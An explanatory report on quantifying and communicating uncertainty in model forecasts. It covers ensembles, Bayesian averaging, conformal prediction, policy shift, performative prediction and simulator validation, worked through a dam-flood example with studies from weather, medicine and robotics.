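Adding members to an ensemble can't remove errors that all the members share. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* explains that every member uses the same algorithms, so the spread comes only from the starting states and the noise. If the model tends to put rain on the wrong side of a mountain, all 51 members will tend to do it too. Asch and colleagues point out that even an infinitely large ensemble would contain such errors. NOAA, the American weather agency, partly addresses this by combining an AI ensemble with a physics-based one, since the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

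Forecasters can also correct an ensemble using its past errors. A common method replaces the members with a normal (bell-shaped) curve and fits its centre and width to earlier forecasts and outcomes. This helps on average but assumes that the possible outcomes follow that shape. In Wessel and colleagues' test, record heat happened only 0.72 times as often as the corrected IFS forecasts predicted, whereas the raw forecasts had underpredicted it.

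### Bayesian methods

A developer normally fits a model by finding the single best set of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A Bayesian developer keeps many possible sets and gives each a probability. The probabilities assigned before seeing the data are called the prior. If θ stands for the parameters and D for the data, the updated probability is

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ)

so parameters gain probability if they made the observed data likely. The forecast is then the average over all the possible models, weighted by these updated probabilities:

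p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Here y is the river's peak, and x is tonight's situation together with the chosen action.

Suppose two hydrologists disagree about how quickly the valley's soil absorbs rain. Holding the water tonight carries a 5 per cent chance of flood in Anna's model and a 20 per cent chance in Ben's. If the developer considers the models equally probable, the averaged chance is 12.5 per cent. But the developer can also use evidence from last week's storm. The river level that followed had a 10 per cent probability under Anna's model and 30 per cent under Ben's. This makes Ben's model three times as probable as Anna's, or 75 per cent against 25 per cent, and raises the averaged chance of flood to about 16 per cent.

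A developer who started out 90 per cent sure of Anna's model would get about 9 per cent from the same evidence. The two estimates lie on either side of 10 per cent, the point above which a release that removes the danger is worthwhile. So the two developers would give the operator opposite advice after the same storm, only because their priors differed. As more storms came, their estimates would move closer together.

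More data will not help if both models ignore the upstream dam. Bayes' rule divides probability only among the models on the developer's list. If all of them are wrong, the least bad one can still end up with a probability near 100 per cent and produce misleadingly narrow bounds.

The Bayesian approach is good at separating the two kinds of uncertainty. The variance of the forecast is the sum of two terms:

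Var(y) = E[Var(y | θ)] + Var(E[y | θ])

The average variance within each model measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance between the models' predictions measures epistemic uncertainty. If two equally probable models predict peaks of 4.4 m and 4.8 m, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, the aleatoric variance is 0.09 square metres and the epistemic variance is 0.04. More data could remove only the epistemic part, so the dam's owner can use these figures to judge whether another soil gauge is worth buying.

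A Bayesian range, called a credible interval, gives a probability for tonight in particular. Given the prior and the list of models, the peak has a 90 per cent chance of falling inside it. For a large neural network such as AIFS ENS, which has 229 million parameters, averaging over all possible parameter values takes too much computation to do exactly. Developers use approximations instead, such as training several networks from different random starting points and treating them as a sample of plausible models. The result is another ensemble, and someone has to check its coverage in the same way.

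### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets bounds from the errors a model has made in the past. The usual version, split conformal prediction, goes back to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues, according to *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025). The developer splits the data in two, fits the model on one part and measures its errors on the other. Errors on the first part would be misleadingly small, because the developer had already adjusted the model to fit those cases. The calculation has five steps:

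1. Choose α, the share of cases that may fall outside the bounds. For 90 per cent bounds, α is 0.10.
2. Calculate the absolute error, |observed − predicted|, for each of n past cases that the developer did not use to fit the model.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. Find the error ranked ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
5. Subtract this error from the new forecast to get the lower bound, and add it to get the upper bound.

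The dam's log has 99 errors, so the rank is 100 × 0.90 = 90. The 90th smallest error is 0.5 m.

| Action | Predicted peak | 90% bounds | Upper bound compared with the 5.0 m wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 4.6 m | 4.1 to 5.1 m | 0.1 m above |
| Release | 4.1 m | 3.6 to 4.6 m | 0.4 m below |

The reasoning behind the formula is short, and *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) sets it out as a proof. Put tonight's error, which nobody knows yet, in a list with the 99 from the log. If tonight is no different in kind from the other nights, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The chance that it is among the 90 smallest, and so no larger than 0.5 m, is therefore 90 in 100. In general,

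P(the true outcome falls inside the bounds) ≥ 1 − α

This holds for any model, however bad, and for errors of any shape. A bad model simply gets wide bounds.

This condition, called exchangeability, means that the 99 logged nights and tonight would be equally probable in any order. It fails if, for example, tonight's storm is of a kind the log doesn't contain, or if operators start choosing actions differently. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) reports a robot experiment in which the coverage of 90 per cent bounds fell to 55 per cent after a strong shift in how actions were chosen.

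The number of errors in the log limits the confidence level the developer can promise. With 99 errors, 99 per cent bounds have to use the largest error. For 99.5 per cent bounds, the formula requires the 100th smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the developer can't give a finite range.

### An average over nights

The 90 per cent is an average over many nights. It is not the chance that tonight's peak will be between 4.1 and 5.1 m if the operator holds the water. That chance might be 98 per cent on a night of steady drizzle and much lower on a night when the forecasters disagree, but the method uses the same 0.5 m for both. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) states that coverage for the individual case is impossible to achieve, at least without assuming more about the data.

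The promised coverage is also an average over the logs that the developer might have had. A log of 99 nights can happen to contain too few large errors, which makes the bounds too narrow on every later night. If the nights are independent, the long-run coverage from a log of this size has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so 87 or 93 per cent would be unsurprising. With 999 nights, the standard deviation would be about 1 point.

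If the operator releases water, a flood would need a peak above 5.0 m, which is well outside the bounds, so under the guarantee it should happen on no more than 10 per cent of such nights on average. The guarantee sets no such limit if the operator holds the water, because the height of the wall then lies inside the bounds. The bounds don't give the chance of a flood in either case.

Although the two ranges overlap between 4.1 and 4.6 m, the release may still lower the river by about 0.5 m, because more rain than forecast would raise the river under both actions. The operator needs a bound on the error in that 0.5 m difference. In *Dual-Frontier*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the same ranking formula to calculate such a bound for AI agents, and let an agent change its behaviour only if the predicted benefit is larger than the bound. However, their method needs past cases in which the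 true benefit is known. Researchers can often get these by testing an agent with and without the change, but a dam operator can't both hold and release the same water to compare the results.

Developers can combine conformal prediction with an ensemble to get bounds that widen on uncertain days. Asch and colleagues start with the ensemble's own 90 per cent range and add a margin to each end. They widen the margin by 0.9 of a step after every miss and narrow it by 0.1 of a step after every success. With a step of 10 cm, one miss adds 9 cm and nine successes remove it, so the ranges settle at about one miss in ten. This method guarantees the right coverage over a long run of forecasts, without requiring exchangeability. On average, it took only days to come within 1 percentage point of the target. But it helped only marginally with extreme rain, when dam operators need it most.

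### What each method leaves out

| Method | Uncertainty it captures | Uncertainty it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Doubt about the starting state, plus any randomness or differences between models that the developer included | Errors that all members share, including a wrong model structure |
| Bayesian | Chance within each model, and doubt about which model on the list is right | The possibility that every model on the list has the wrong structure |
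| Split conformal | The total size of past errors, whatever caused them | Errors of a kind that never occurred in the past cases |

Split conformal prediction handles a wrong model structure best, because the structure's effects are already in the log. If the river model has the wrong shape for the channel, that error has worsened its forecasts every night, and the 0.5 m includes it. The method doesn't separate errors caused by the channel, the rain forecast and chance, so the developer can't use it to decide what to improve.

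The bounds also can't account for something that hasn't happened yet. None of the 99 errors reflects an early release from the upstream dam, which would raise the peak 0.5 m above the level expected if the operator held the water. That would use up the whole margin even if the rain forecast were exactly right, so the assumptions log has to cover this risk.

### What a published bound must state

A range such as "4.1 to 5.1 m" cannot be checked without further information, which the dam's developer should publish with it.

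| Item | Entry for the dam model |
|---|---|
| **Quantity** | Highest river level at the flood wall, as measured by the gauge there |
| **Level** | 90%, as an average over nights |
| **Method** | Split conformal prediction, using absolute errors |
| **Time span** | The night after an evening forecast |
| **Calibration data and date** | 99 nights from the past five winters, ending last March, with the current version of the model |
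| **Coverage for important subgroups** | Not yet calculated for large storms |

The description of the quantity has to include the place and the source of the measurements, because bounds that are right for a grid square may be wrong for a single gauge or a whole valley. The time span matters because errors and spread change at different rates with lead time, as they did for IFS. If the method is named, readers can tell whether the 90 per cent depends on a prior, an ensemble's spread or past errors.

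The date matters because a model's errors can change even if the model doesn't. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that when ECMWF tested a new way of estimating the current state of the atmosphere, which AIFS takes as input, the existing model's temperature errors grew by up to 20 per cent. ECMWF therefore upgraded AIFS and the estimation system on the same day. If the dam model's errors grew by 20 per cent after a similar change, its 90 per cent bounds would need a margin of 0.6 m, and the 0.5 m in the log would be out of date.

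Coverage for subgroups is the easiest item to leave out, because overall coverage can look perfect even when coverage for one group is poor. Suppose a hospital's model predicts how long patients will stay, and its bounds contain the actual length of stay for 92 per cent of adults but only 72 per cent of children. If one patient in ten is a child, overall coverage is exactly 90 per cent. Staff on a children's ward who saw only this figure would expect 10 patients in every 100 to fall outside the bounds, but 28 would.

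## When do stated confidence bounds stop being true?

The dam's 90 per cent bounds come from the model's errors on 99 past nights. They can become wrong if storms grow more common, operators start choosing different actions, someone uses the model to predict further ahead, or people change their behaviour because of the forecast. The screen would still show the same 0.5 m margin in every case.

### Calm nights and stormy nights

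The error was larger than 0.5 m on nine of the 99 nights, so the bounds would have contained the river's peak on 91 per cent of nights, slightly more than the stated rate. But misses were much more common in storms.

| Nights | Number | Misses | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 79 | 4 | 95% |
| Stormy | 20 | 5 | 75% |
| All | 99 | 9 | 91% |

The bounds failed one time in four before storms, when the operator needs them most. Overall coverage also depends on how often storms occur. In a winter with storms on half the nights, it would fall to about 85 per cent, even if the model did as well as before on each kind of night. Twenty nights is a small sample, though, so the long-run coverage in storms could be anywhere from about 50 to 90 per cent.

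The developer can calculate separate bounds for storms. With 20 storm nights, the conformal formula uses the 19th smallest error. Suppose this is 0.8 m. The range then widens to 3.8 to 5.4 m if the operator holds the water, and to 3.3 to 4.9 m if the operator releases some. A release still keeps the upper bound below the 5.0 m wall, but by 0.1 m instead of 0.4 m. Tonight's storm is also larger than any of the 20, so even 0.8 m may be too small.

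A group needs at least nine nights before the formula gives a finite 90 per cent range, so the developer can't keep dividing the log into smaller groups, such as storms on wet ground or storms in spring. Separate bounds also help only with groups that somebody thought to check.

### The Epic sepsis model

The mix of cases a model handles can also change when a new organisation starts using it. The Epic Sepsis Model is an example. Its developer reported a score above 0.80 for ranking sick patients above healthy ones. The first version was a regression with fixed coefficients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so it weighed the same information in the same way at every hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of this version produced scores from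 0.47, which is slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, which is about what the developer had reported.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It combines many decision trees, trains on each hospital's own data and uses a newer definition of sepsis. The finding that the tool missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis predates this version, so it doesn't describe the current model.

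*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. The scores improved to between 0.82 and 0.92, but performance still varied a lot between institutions. Staff received many alerts, and only a small share of the flagged patients had sepsis. This can happen even when a model ranks patients well, because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose 20 patients in 1,000 have it, and the model flags 16 of them along with 98 (10 per cent) of the other 980. Only 14 per cent of the 114 flagged patients would have sepsis.

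The study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients. This is more important when hospitals train the model locally, because two hospitals may then run models that have the same name but behave differently.

### What if the operator holds the water?

Operators released water on 18 of the 20 stormy nights and held it on only two. The 0.8 m margin therefore mostly describes what happens after a release. The two nights of holding are too few to support a 90 per cent range for that choice, because with two errors the conformal formula gives a finite range only up to a level of two in three, or 67 per cent. Those nights may also have been unusual, because operators probably held the water when the storm looked mild.

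A policy is the rule or habit by which someone chooses actions. If the dam's owner told operators to hold water more often to save it for summer, that would be a policy shift. The river and the model would stay the same, but the old margin would no longer describe the errors operators could expect.

Statisticians can partly correct for this by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new policy. The weight is a density ratio, which measures how much more common a case will be in future than it was in the log. If the weather stays the same and only the choice of action changes, the ratio is

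w = (chance of the action under the new policy) / (chance of the action under the old policy)

Suppose the new policy is to hold on half of all stormy nights. Operators used to hold on 10 per cent of them, so each hold night gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each release night gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

Weighted conformal prediction then sorts the errors, counts each one according to its weight, and stops at 90 per cent of the total weight. The total includes tonight's case, whose error is still unknown and is treated as infinite. If the operator plans to hold tonight, the past nights have a combined weight of 20 and tonight has a weight of 5. The past errors then make up only 80 per cent of the total, so the method gives no finite 90 per cent range, which is correct because the log has too little evidence for one.

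With more data, reweighting can work well. Mittal and Gupta tested it on a model that predicts what a robot arm's camera will see next, using 192 recorded steps of a real arm picking, pushing and folding things. The model made larger errors when the arm made larger movements, so they drew their calibration cases mostly from small movements and their test cases mostly from large ones. They increased this shift in stages and repeated each test 50 times.

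| Strength of shift | Ordinary 90% bounds | Reweighted 90% bounds | Effective number of calibration cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| Mild | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| Moderate | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| Strong | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

As the last column shows, when a few cases have most of the weight, 500 errors are only about as informative as 73 equally weighted ones. By the same calculation, the dam's 20 stormy nights would count as about seven. Mittal and Gupta also tried capping the weights at 5. Under the strong shift, this raised the effective number of errors from 73 to 125 but lowered coverage to 83.8 per cent.

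They estimated the weights with a simple classifier that learned to tell calibration cases from test cases. The classifier needs only the situations and actions, so a deployer could estimate the weights before any outcomes were known. But the experiment favoured the method, because the researchers created the shift themselves in a form the classifier could represent exactly, and they drew both the calibration and test cases from the same 192 steps. The guarantee covers predictions one step ahead, and it requires that the same action in the same situation still has the same chances of each outcome. Reweighting data from earlier nights would therefore not correct the bounds if a flood had moved gravel in the river channel.

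Reweighting also cannot make up for actions that are missing from the data. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) trained video models to choose how a robot arm should push blocks across a table. They scored the choices by regret, where 0 is the best available action and 1 is the average for a random one. When 5 per cent of the training clips showed something other than the arm's default action, reweighting during training cut regret from 0.25 to 0.17 in simulation. When only 0.5 per cent of the clips showed other actions, regret was 0.72 or 0.73 with or without reweighting. Adding 300 clips of the missing actions reduced it to 0.29.

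Reweighting did help with data this scarce in two of the paper's other tests, so there is no fixed percentage below which it fails. The dam's owner could collect the missing evidence by holding water in small storms first, when an error would do little harm, although small storms are an imperfect guide to large ones.

### How errors grow over a long forecast

In a rollout, each step passes its error on to the next. Let e be the largest new error the model makes in one step, and let L be the most by which a step can multiply an error that is already there. After one step, the error is at most e. The second step multiplies this by L and adds another e, giving e + Le. The third gives e + Le + L²e. After H steps, the error is at most

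e(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = e(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1)

as long as L is not exactly 1, in which case the sum is simply eH. If e = 0.1, L = 1.2 and H = 10, the limit is 0.1 × (6.19 − 1)/0.2, or about 2.6. Ten steps can therefore produce an error 26 times as large as one step.

| Largest error after | L = 0.8 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 steps | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
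| 10 steps | 0.45 | 1.00 | 2.60 |
| 20 steps | 0.49 | 2.00 | 18.67 |

L can be below 1 if the system corrects small errors. For example, if the dam model slightly overestimates the water in the lake, it may also predict a slightly larger outflow over the spillway, which shrinks the error. But if the gates open automatically at a certain lake level, a tiny error near that level could change the whole forecast.

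The formula describes the worst case, in which every error is in the same direction. Real errors partly cancel, so developers have to measure how fast the combined error grows. In *DreamLedger*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured this for a simulated drone flying indoors, with predictions from half a second to five seconds ahead. Failures generally became more common the further ahead the models predicted, though one model was an exception in areas with few visual features.

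The dam's margins come from complete overnight forecasts, so they already include any growth in error during the night. A three-day forecast would need its own log. Some developers avoid the problem by keeping rollouts short, which *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* describes as a way to control model bias.

When someone compares plans by their total benefit, errors can add up even faster, because one wrong state can affect the benefit at every later step. Zhu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error in which the part caused by wrong transitions grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Going from 10 steps to 20 makes that part about four times as large.

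Searching through many plans makes stated confidence bounds less reliable. Wang and colleagues warn that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. If a program compared 200 release schedules and chose the one with the lowest predicted peak, it would tend to choose one whose peak the model had underestimated. The usual 90 per cent bounds would then contain the true peak less than 90 per cent of the time.

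### Predictions that change what happens

A flood forecast can affect people, though not the storm itself. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions "performative" when they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. The idea is much older than machine learning, and *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces it back almost a century to work on economic forecasting.

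Suppose a navigation app forecasts that a bypass will take 20 minutes, and this attracts so many drivers that the trip takes 30. The developer changes the forecast to 30 minutes, some drivers stay away, and the trip takes 25. If each extra minute in the forecast shortens the real trip by half a minute, and the developer keeps updating the forecast to the latest trip time, the two will settle at about 27 minutes. But if each extra minute shortens the trip by a minute and a half, the trips will take 30, 15 and then 37.5 minutes, and the swings will keep growing.

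Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data that result from using it. They work out when repeated retraining reaches such a model. A later review, also titled *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes similar proofs for more complicated settings, such as several organisations retraining at once. All of these proofs require limits on how the data respond to the model.

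Conformal prediction has a similar limit. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) shows that this limit depends on how sensitive the data are to the model in use. If the sensitivity is 1 or more, the only way to guarantee the stated coverage in every such setting is to give a range that includes every possible outcome, which is useless. Below 1, even the best method may fall short of the stated coverage, by an amount that grows as the sensitivity approaches 1. Raising the sensitivity from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the minimum shortfall about five times as large, and a developer would need about 25 times as many cases to offset this. These are worst-case results, so the bounds may still be accurate in a particular setting, but someone has to check them there after the model goes into use.

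*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) argues that such effects are common whenever predictions concern people, and are sometimes the purpose of the prediction. For example, a hospital predicts illness to prevent it. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the records may show a false alarm. Retraining the model on those records could cause it to underestimate the risk for similar patients.

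### When no probability is defensible

The dam model has no good way to estimate the chance that the upstream operator will release water tonight, because no storm this large is on record. One expert might say 5 per cent and another 30 per cent, and nobody could tell from the log which was right. Planners call this deep uncertainty, and many prefer to compare scenarios without giving them probabilities.

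| Action | No upstream release | Upstream release |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 4.6 m, cost 0 | 5.1 m, cost 10 |
| Release | 4.1 m, cost 1 | 4.6 m, cost 1 |

If the operator holds and the upstream dam releases water, the loss is 9 units more than it had to be. If the operator releases and the upstream dam does not, the avoidable loss is 1 unit. Someone who wants to minimize the largest avoidable loss would therefore release.

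This method avoids false precision. A single forecast that averaged the two scenarios might show a peak of 4.7 m, which would hide that one of them floods the town.

One objection is that the operator can't avoid probabilities. If the predicted peaks are right, releasing costs less on average only when the chance of an upstream release is above 10 per cent, so anyone who releases is acting as if the chance were that high. A second objection is that the result depends on who chooses the scenarios, and one far-fetched disaster can outweigh everything else. A developer can address the first objection by displaying the 10 per cent threshold next to the table. The operator then only has to judge whether the chance is higher or lower than that, which is easier than giving an exact figure.

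Each scenario still needs bounds, because the forecast within it can be wrong. If the upstream dam releases water tonight, the storm margin of 0.8 m gives an upper bound of 5.4 m.

### What a simulator should show before anyone relies on it

Carmakers and robotics researchers increasingly use learned world models to test other software. The model generates video of a road, the driving software reacts, and the tester counts the crashes. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, argue that testers should validate the simulator first. These models mostly learn from recordings of what human drivers chose to do, so their predictions are least reliable for actions that drivers rarely took. The dam log likewise has few examples of holding water during storms.

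They propose five levels of evidence, separate from Dalrymple and colleagues' levels for explicit world models. A simulator must pass each level before it can qualify for the next.

| Level | What a tester may conclude | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic, which supports no conclusion about the software | Scores for visual quality and smooth motion |
| L1 | Different actions produce different futures | Tests showing that the video changes with the action |
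| L2 | Results are valid within stated conditions and a stated time span | Declared limits, checks against real behaviour, and refusal of cases outside the limits |
| L3 | Failures at or beyond the limits are visible, and testers can tell whether the simulator or the software caused them | Known signs of failure and a method for separating the causes |
| L4 | Within the limits, software that does well in simulation also does well on real roads | A measured correlation between simulated and real results |

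Oefinger and colleagues tried the lower levels on two driving models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. They gave each model 400 driving clips, each with a manoeuvre to carry out, then used another program to identify the manoeuvre in the generated video.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Standard video quality score (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre (chance is 12.5%) | 33% | 54% |
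| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Time before the average error exceeds half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produced better-looking video, but Epona stayed close to the commanded path for twice as long. Choosing a simulator by video quality would therefore have meant picking the one that was worse at following actions. In both models, the error grew roughly linearly, much as the rollout formula gives when L = 1.

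Results from two models are enough to show that realism and action-following may not go together, but not how often this happens. The authors add that the comparison was not fully equal, because they used existing videos for Vista and generated new ones for Epona. The program that identified the manoeuvres was right about 94 per cent of the time on real clips. The time limits measure only how long the video followed the command. Nobody checked whether a real car would have moved in that way, so neither model completed L2. The levels are a proposal based on how engineers approve older simulators, and the authors have not yet shown that they are sufficient or in the right order.

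### Refusing to rely on a prediction

Checking individual predictions can be more useful than approving a whole model, because a model may be reliable for one action and not for another. In Kim and colleagues' method, a program takes the benefit the model predicts for its chosen action over an alternative and subtracts an allowance for error. The allowance grows with the model's past errors and with how poorly the data cover the actions involved. The decision passes if the result is high enough for every alternative.

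In the simulated block-pushing task, the 22 per cent of decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. When the researchers instead selected the 22 per cent with the most accurate-looking video, regret was 0.49, which was worse than the 0.26 for the rest.

Following every prediction from a world model can be worse than not using one. Zhu and colleagues tested AI agents on three sets of tasks that require software tools. An agent built on the language model Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on an average of 63 per cent of tasks without a world model and 51 per cent when it always followed one. It succeeded on 92 per cent when it followed only predictions whose expected benefit exceeded the possible error.

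While in use, a system can also keep learning which predictions to refuse. Li and colleagues had robots record every prediction they relied on and whether it came true, grouped by conditions, location and time span. If similar predictions had often failed, the robot looked again or moved more cautiously. With these checks, a simulated drone with a poorly trained model acted on 62 per cent fewer predictions that turned out to be wrong. It reached its goal on 68 per cent of flights with or without the checks, although the sample was too small to rule out a real difference.

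Refusal can also stop people or machines from completing tasks. In another test, Li and colleagues added obstacles to one part of a simulated map. Using the full record cut failures by 53 per cent compared with a checker that had no access to past results, but it also reduced how often the robot reached its goal, from 39 to 29 per cent of the time. The record also contains outcomes only for predictions that the robot acted on. With the poorly trained model, predictions overall failed about 10 percentage points more often than the record indicated.

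The dam's developer could write a similar rule into the software. The software would remove the claim of 90 per cent coverage from the screen if the storm was larger than any in the log, or if the log had fewer than nine comparable nights for the chosen action. Tonight, the size of the storm would trigger the rule for both actions, and the shortage of comparable nights would also trigger it for holding. The screen could still show the ranges as a rough guide, with the reason for removing the claim beside each one.

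The owner would also have to decide what happens next. Passing the case to a person, which researchers call deferral, helps only if that person has other evidence or a safe default. At this dam, the default could be to release water before any storm outside the model's domain of validity, at a cost of 1 unit each time.

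## How should uncertainty be shown to the person who decides?

A screen could present the information in the dam's log in several ways. It might show the predicted peak with a range around it, the chance of a flood, or the words "flood unlikely". All three could be accurate, yet an operator might hold the water after reading one and release it after reading another.

### Six ways to show one forecast

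The examples below use the log's 20 stormy nights and assume the operator holds the water.

| Form | What the screen would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Words** | A flood is unlikely | Readers attach different probabilities to the same word |
| **Percentage** | 25% chance of a flood | Hides that the figure comes from only 20 nights |
| **Range** | 3.8 to 5.4 m, 90% of the time | Doesn't give the chance of passing 5.0 m |
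| **Frequency** | On 5 of 20 stormy nights, the river peaked more than 0.4 m above the forecast | The reader has to know that the wall is 0.4 m above tonight's forecast |
| **Picture** | Twenty possible river levels, drawn as lines | Viewers may give too much weight to one line |
| **Statement about the evidence** | Weak evidence: tonight's storm is larger than all 20 | Doesn't say how likely a flood is |

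A percentage is clear only if readers know what it is a percentage of. In 2005, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues reported in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* that many people in five cities misunderstood that phrase. Some thought it meant rain for 30 per cent of the day, and others thought it meant rain over 30 per cent of the area.

Ranges can mislead in a similar way. In *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users and the Impact of Visualizations* (2013), Savelli and Joslyn found that some people who saw a range for a single temperature mistook its ends for the day's high and low. A dam operator could likewise read "3.8 to 5.4 m" as the lowest and highest levels the river will reach overnight.

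Plots that show many possible outcomes make clear how much the forecasts disagree, but viewers can read too much into individual lines. *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) found that people looking at hurricane maps expected more damage at a place if one of the drawn tracks crossed it. The tracks were only a sample of the possible ones, so a place just off a track faced almost the same danger.

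Emergency managers differ in how they want uncertainty expressed. For *From scientific models to decisions*, Dhungana, Doyle and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 scientists and 15 decision-makers who deal with natural hazards in New Zealand. One official remembered scientists describing an earthquake risk as a 40 per cent chance of recurrence or a once-in-40-years event, and said such figures meant nothing without advanced mathematics. Another had pressed a scientist for this kind of number. The two descriptions the first official remembered are also very different, since an event that happens once in 40 years on average has a 2.5 per cent chance in any one year.

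A third official thought a number was less useful than knowing what the model was built on, for example that it used an old elevation map when a better survey existed. Scientists had told this official that a flood model left out the sea walls, and the assumptions log records facts of this kind. Several people on both sides liked scenarios, and one decision-maker described combining a best case and a worst case with local experience. The researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts, so the interviews show what some officials need but not how common each need is.

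### Likelihood and confidence

The likelihood of a flood, such as 25 per cent, is different from how far to trust that estimate, which may rest on weak evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a separate scale for each. It rates confidence from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far researchers agree. It expresses likelihood with a fixed list of phrases, each tied to a range of probabilities.

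American intelligence agencies make the same distinction between confidence and likelihood in Intelligence Community Directive 203, their standard for written analysis. An analyst's confidence depends on the sources and reasoning behind a judgement. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood phrase in the same sentence, as in "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely", because readers could confuse the two.

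| Phrase | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| **Virtually or almost certain** | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| **Very likely** | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| **Likely** | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| **About as likely as not, or roughly even** | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| **Unlikely** | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| **Very unlikely** | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| **Exceptionally unlikely, or almost no chance** | 0–1% | 1–5% |

The scales use different words for some probabilities. A 60 per cent chance is "likely" to an intelligence analyst and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. A phrase can also cover probabilities on both sides of a decision threshold. At the dam, releasing water is worthwhile if it removes a flood risk above 10 per cent, but "very unlikely" in ICD 203 covers 5 to 20 per cent, so an operator who read that phrase wouldn't know whether to release.

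Readers who haven't seen the scale disagree much more. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, described an early case in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. A 1951 official estimate had called an invasion of Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but when he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ran from 20 to 80 per cent.

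Budescu, Por and colleagues later tested the IPCC's probability phrases on members of the public in 24 countries (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, 2014). People generally took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. For example, they read "very likely" as a lower probability than the official one. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase brought their answers closer to the official meaning. A screen that describes probability in words should therefore show the numerical range too.

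### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Some experts fear that admitting uncertainty will make people stop listening. A scientist told Dhungana and colleagues that talk of uncertainty can quickly lead people to say they don't believe anything the scientists produce.

Experiments suggest that showing uncertainty usually reduces trust only a little, at least when the uncertainty is given as a number. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Readers saw figures on subjects such as unemployment, with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range slightly reduced trust in the figure and its source, while a vague verbal warning that the figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more. However, the figures were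 facts about the present, not predictions, and readers did not have to act on them.

In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error* (2012), Joslyn and LeClerc had participants play the manager of a road company, who could pay to salt the roads or risk a larger penalty if they froze. Those who saw the chance of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only a predicted temperature. They salted more often when it was worthwhile and less often when it wasn't. They were also less inclined to ignore a forecast after an earlier one had been wrong, perhaps because a 30 per cent chance of freezing already implies that the roads often won't freeze.

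Advice on whether to salt the roads didn't improve decisions when it came without a probability. People did best when they had both the advice and the probability. But the same advice suited everyone in the experiment because they all faced the same costs. People at the dam may disagree about the costs, so advice that suits one of them could be wrong for another.

### The dam operator's decision

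If the water is held, the river is forecast to peak 0.4 m below the top of the wall. The river peaked more than 0.4 m above the forecast on 7 of the 99 nights in the log, which gives a flood risk of about 7 per cent. If a flood is a loss of 10 units, the expected loss from holding is 0.7 units. Releasing the water loses 1 unit, so holding has the lower expected loss. This assumes that the risk of a flood after a release is zero, since the river would have to peak more than 0.9 m above its forecast.

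But a storm is coming, and five of those seven nights were among the 20 stormy ones, when the bounds also failed most often. The risk on a stormy night is 5 in 20, or 25 per cent. The expected loss from holding is then 2.5, and releasing has a lower expected loss. That would remain true even if releasing left some risk, as long as that risk was below 15 per cent.

Both percentages describe the log correctly. But showing the operator 7 per cent would lead them towards the wrong choice tonight, because that figure averages the storm with 79 calm nights. Which comparison group is used matters more here than whether the risk is given in words or numbers.

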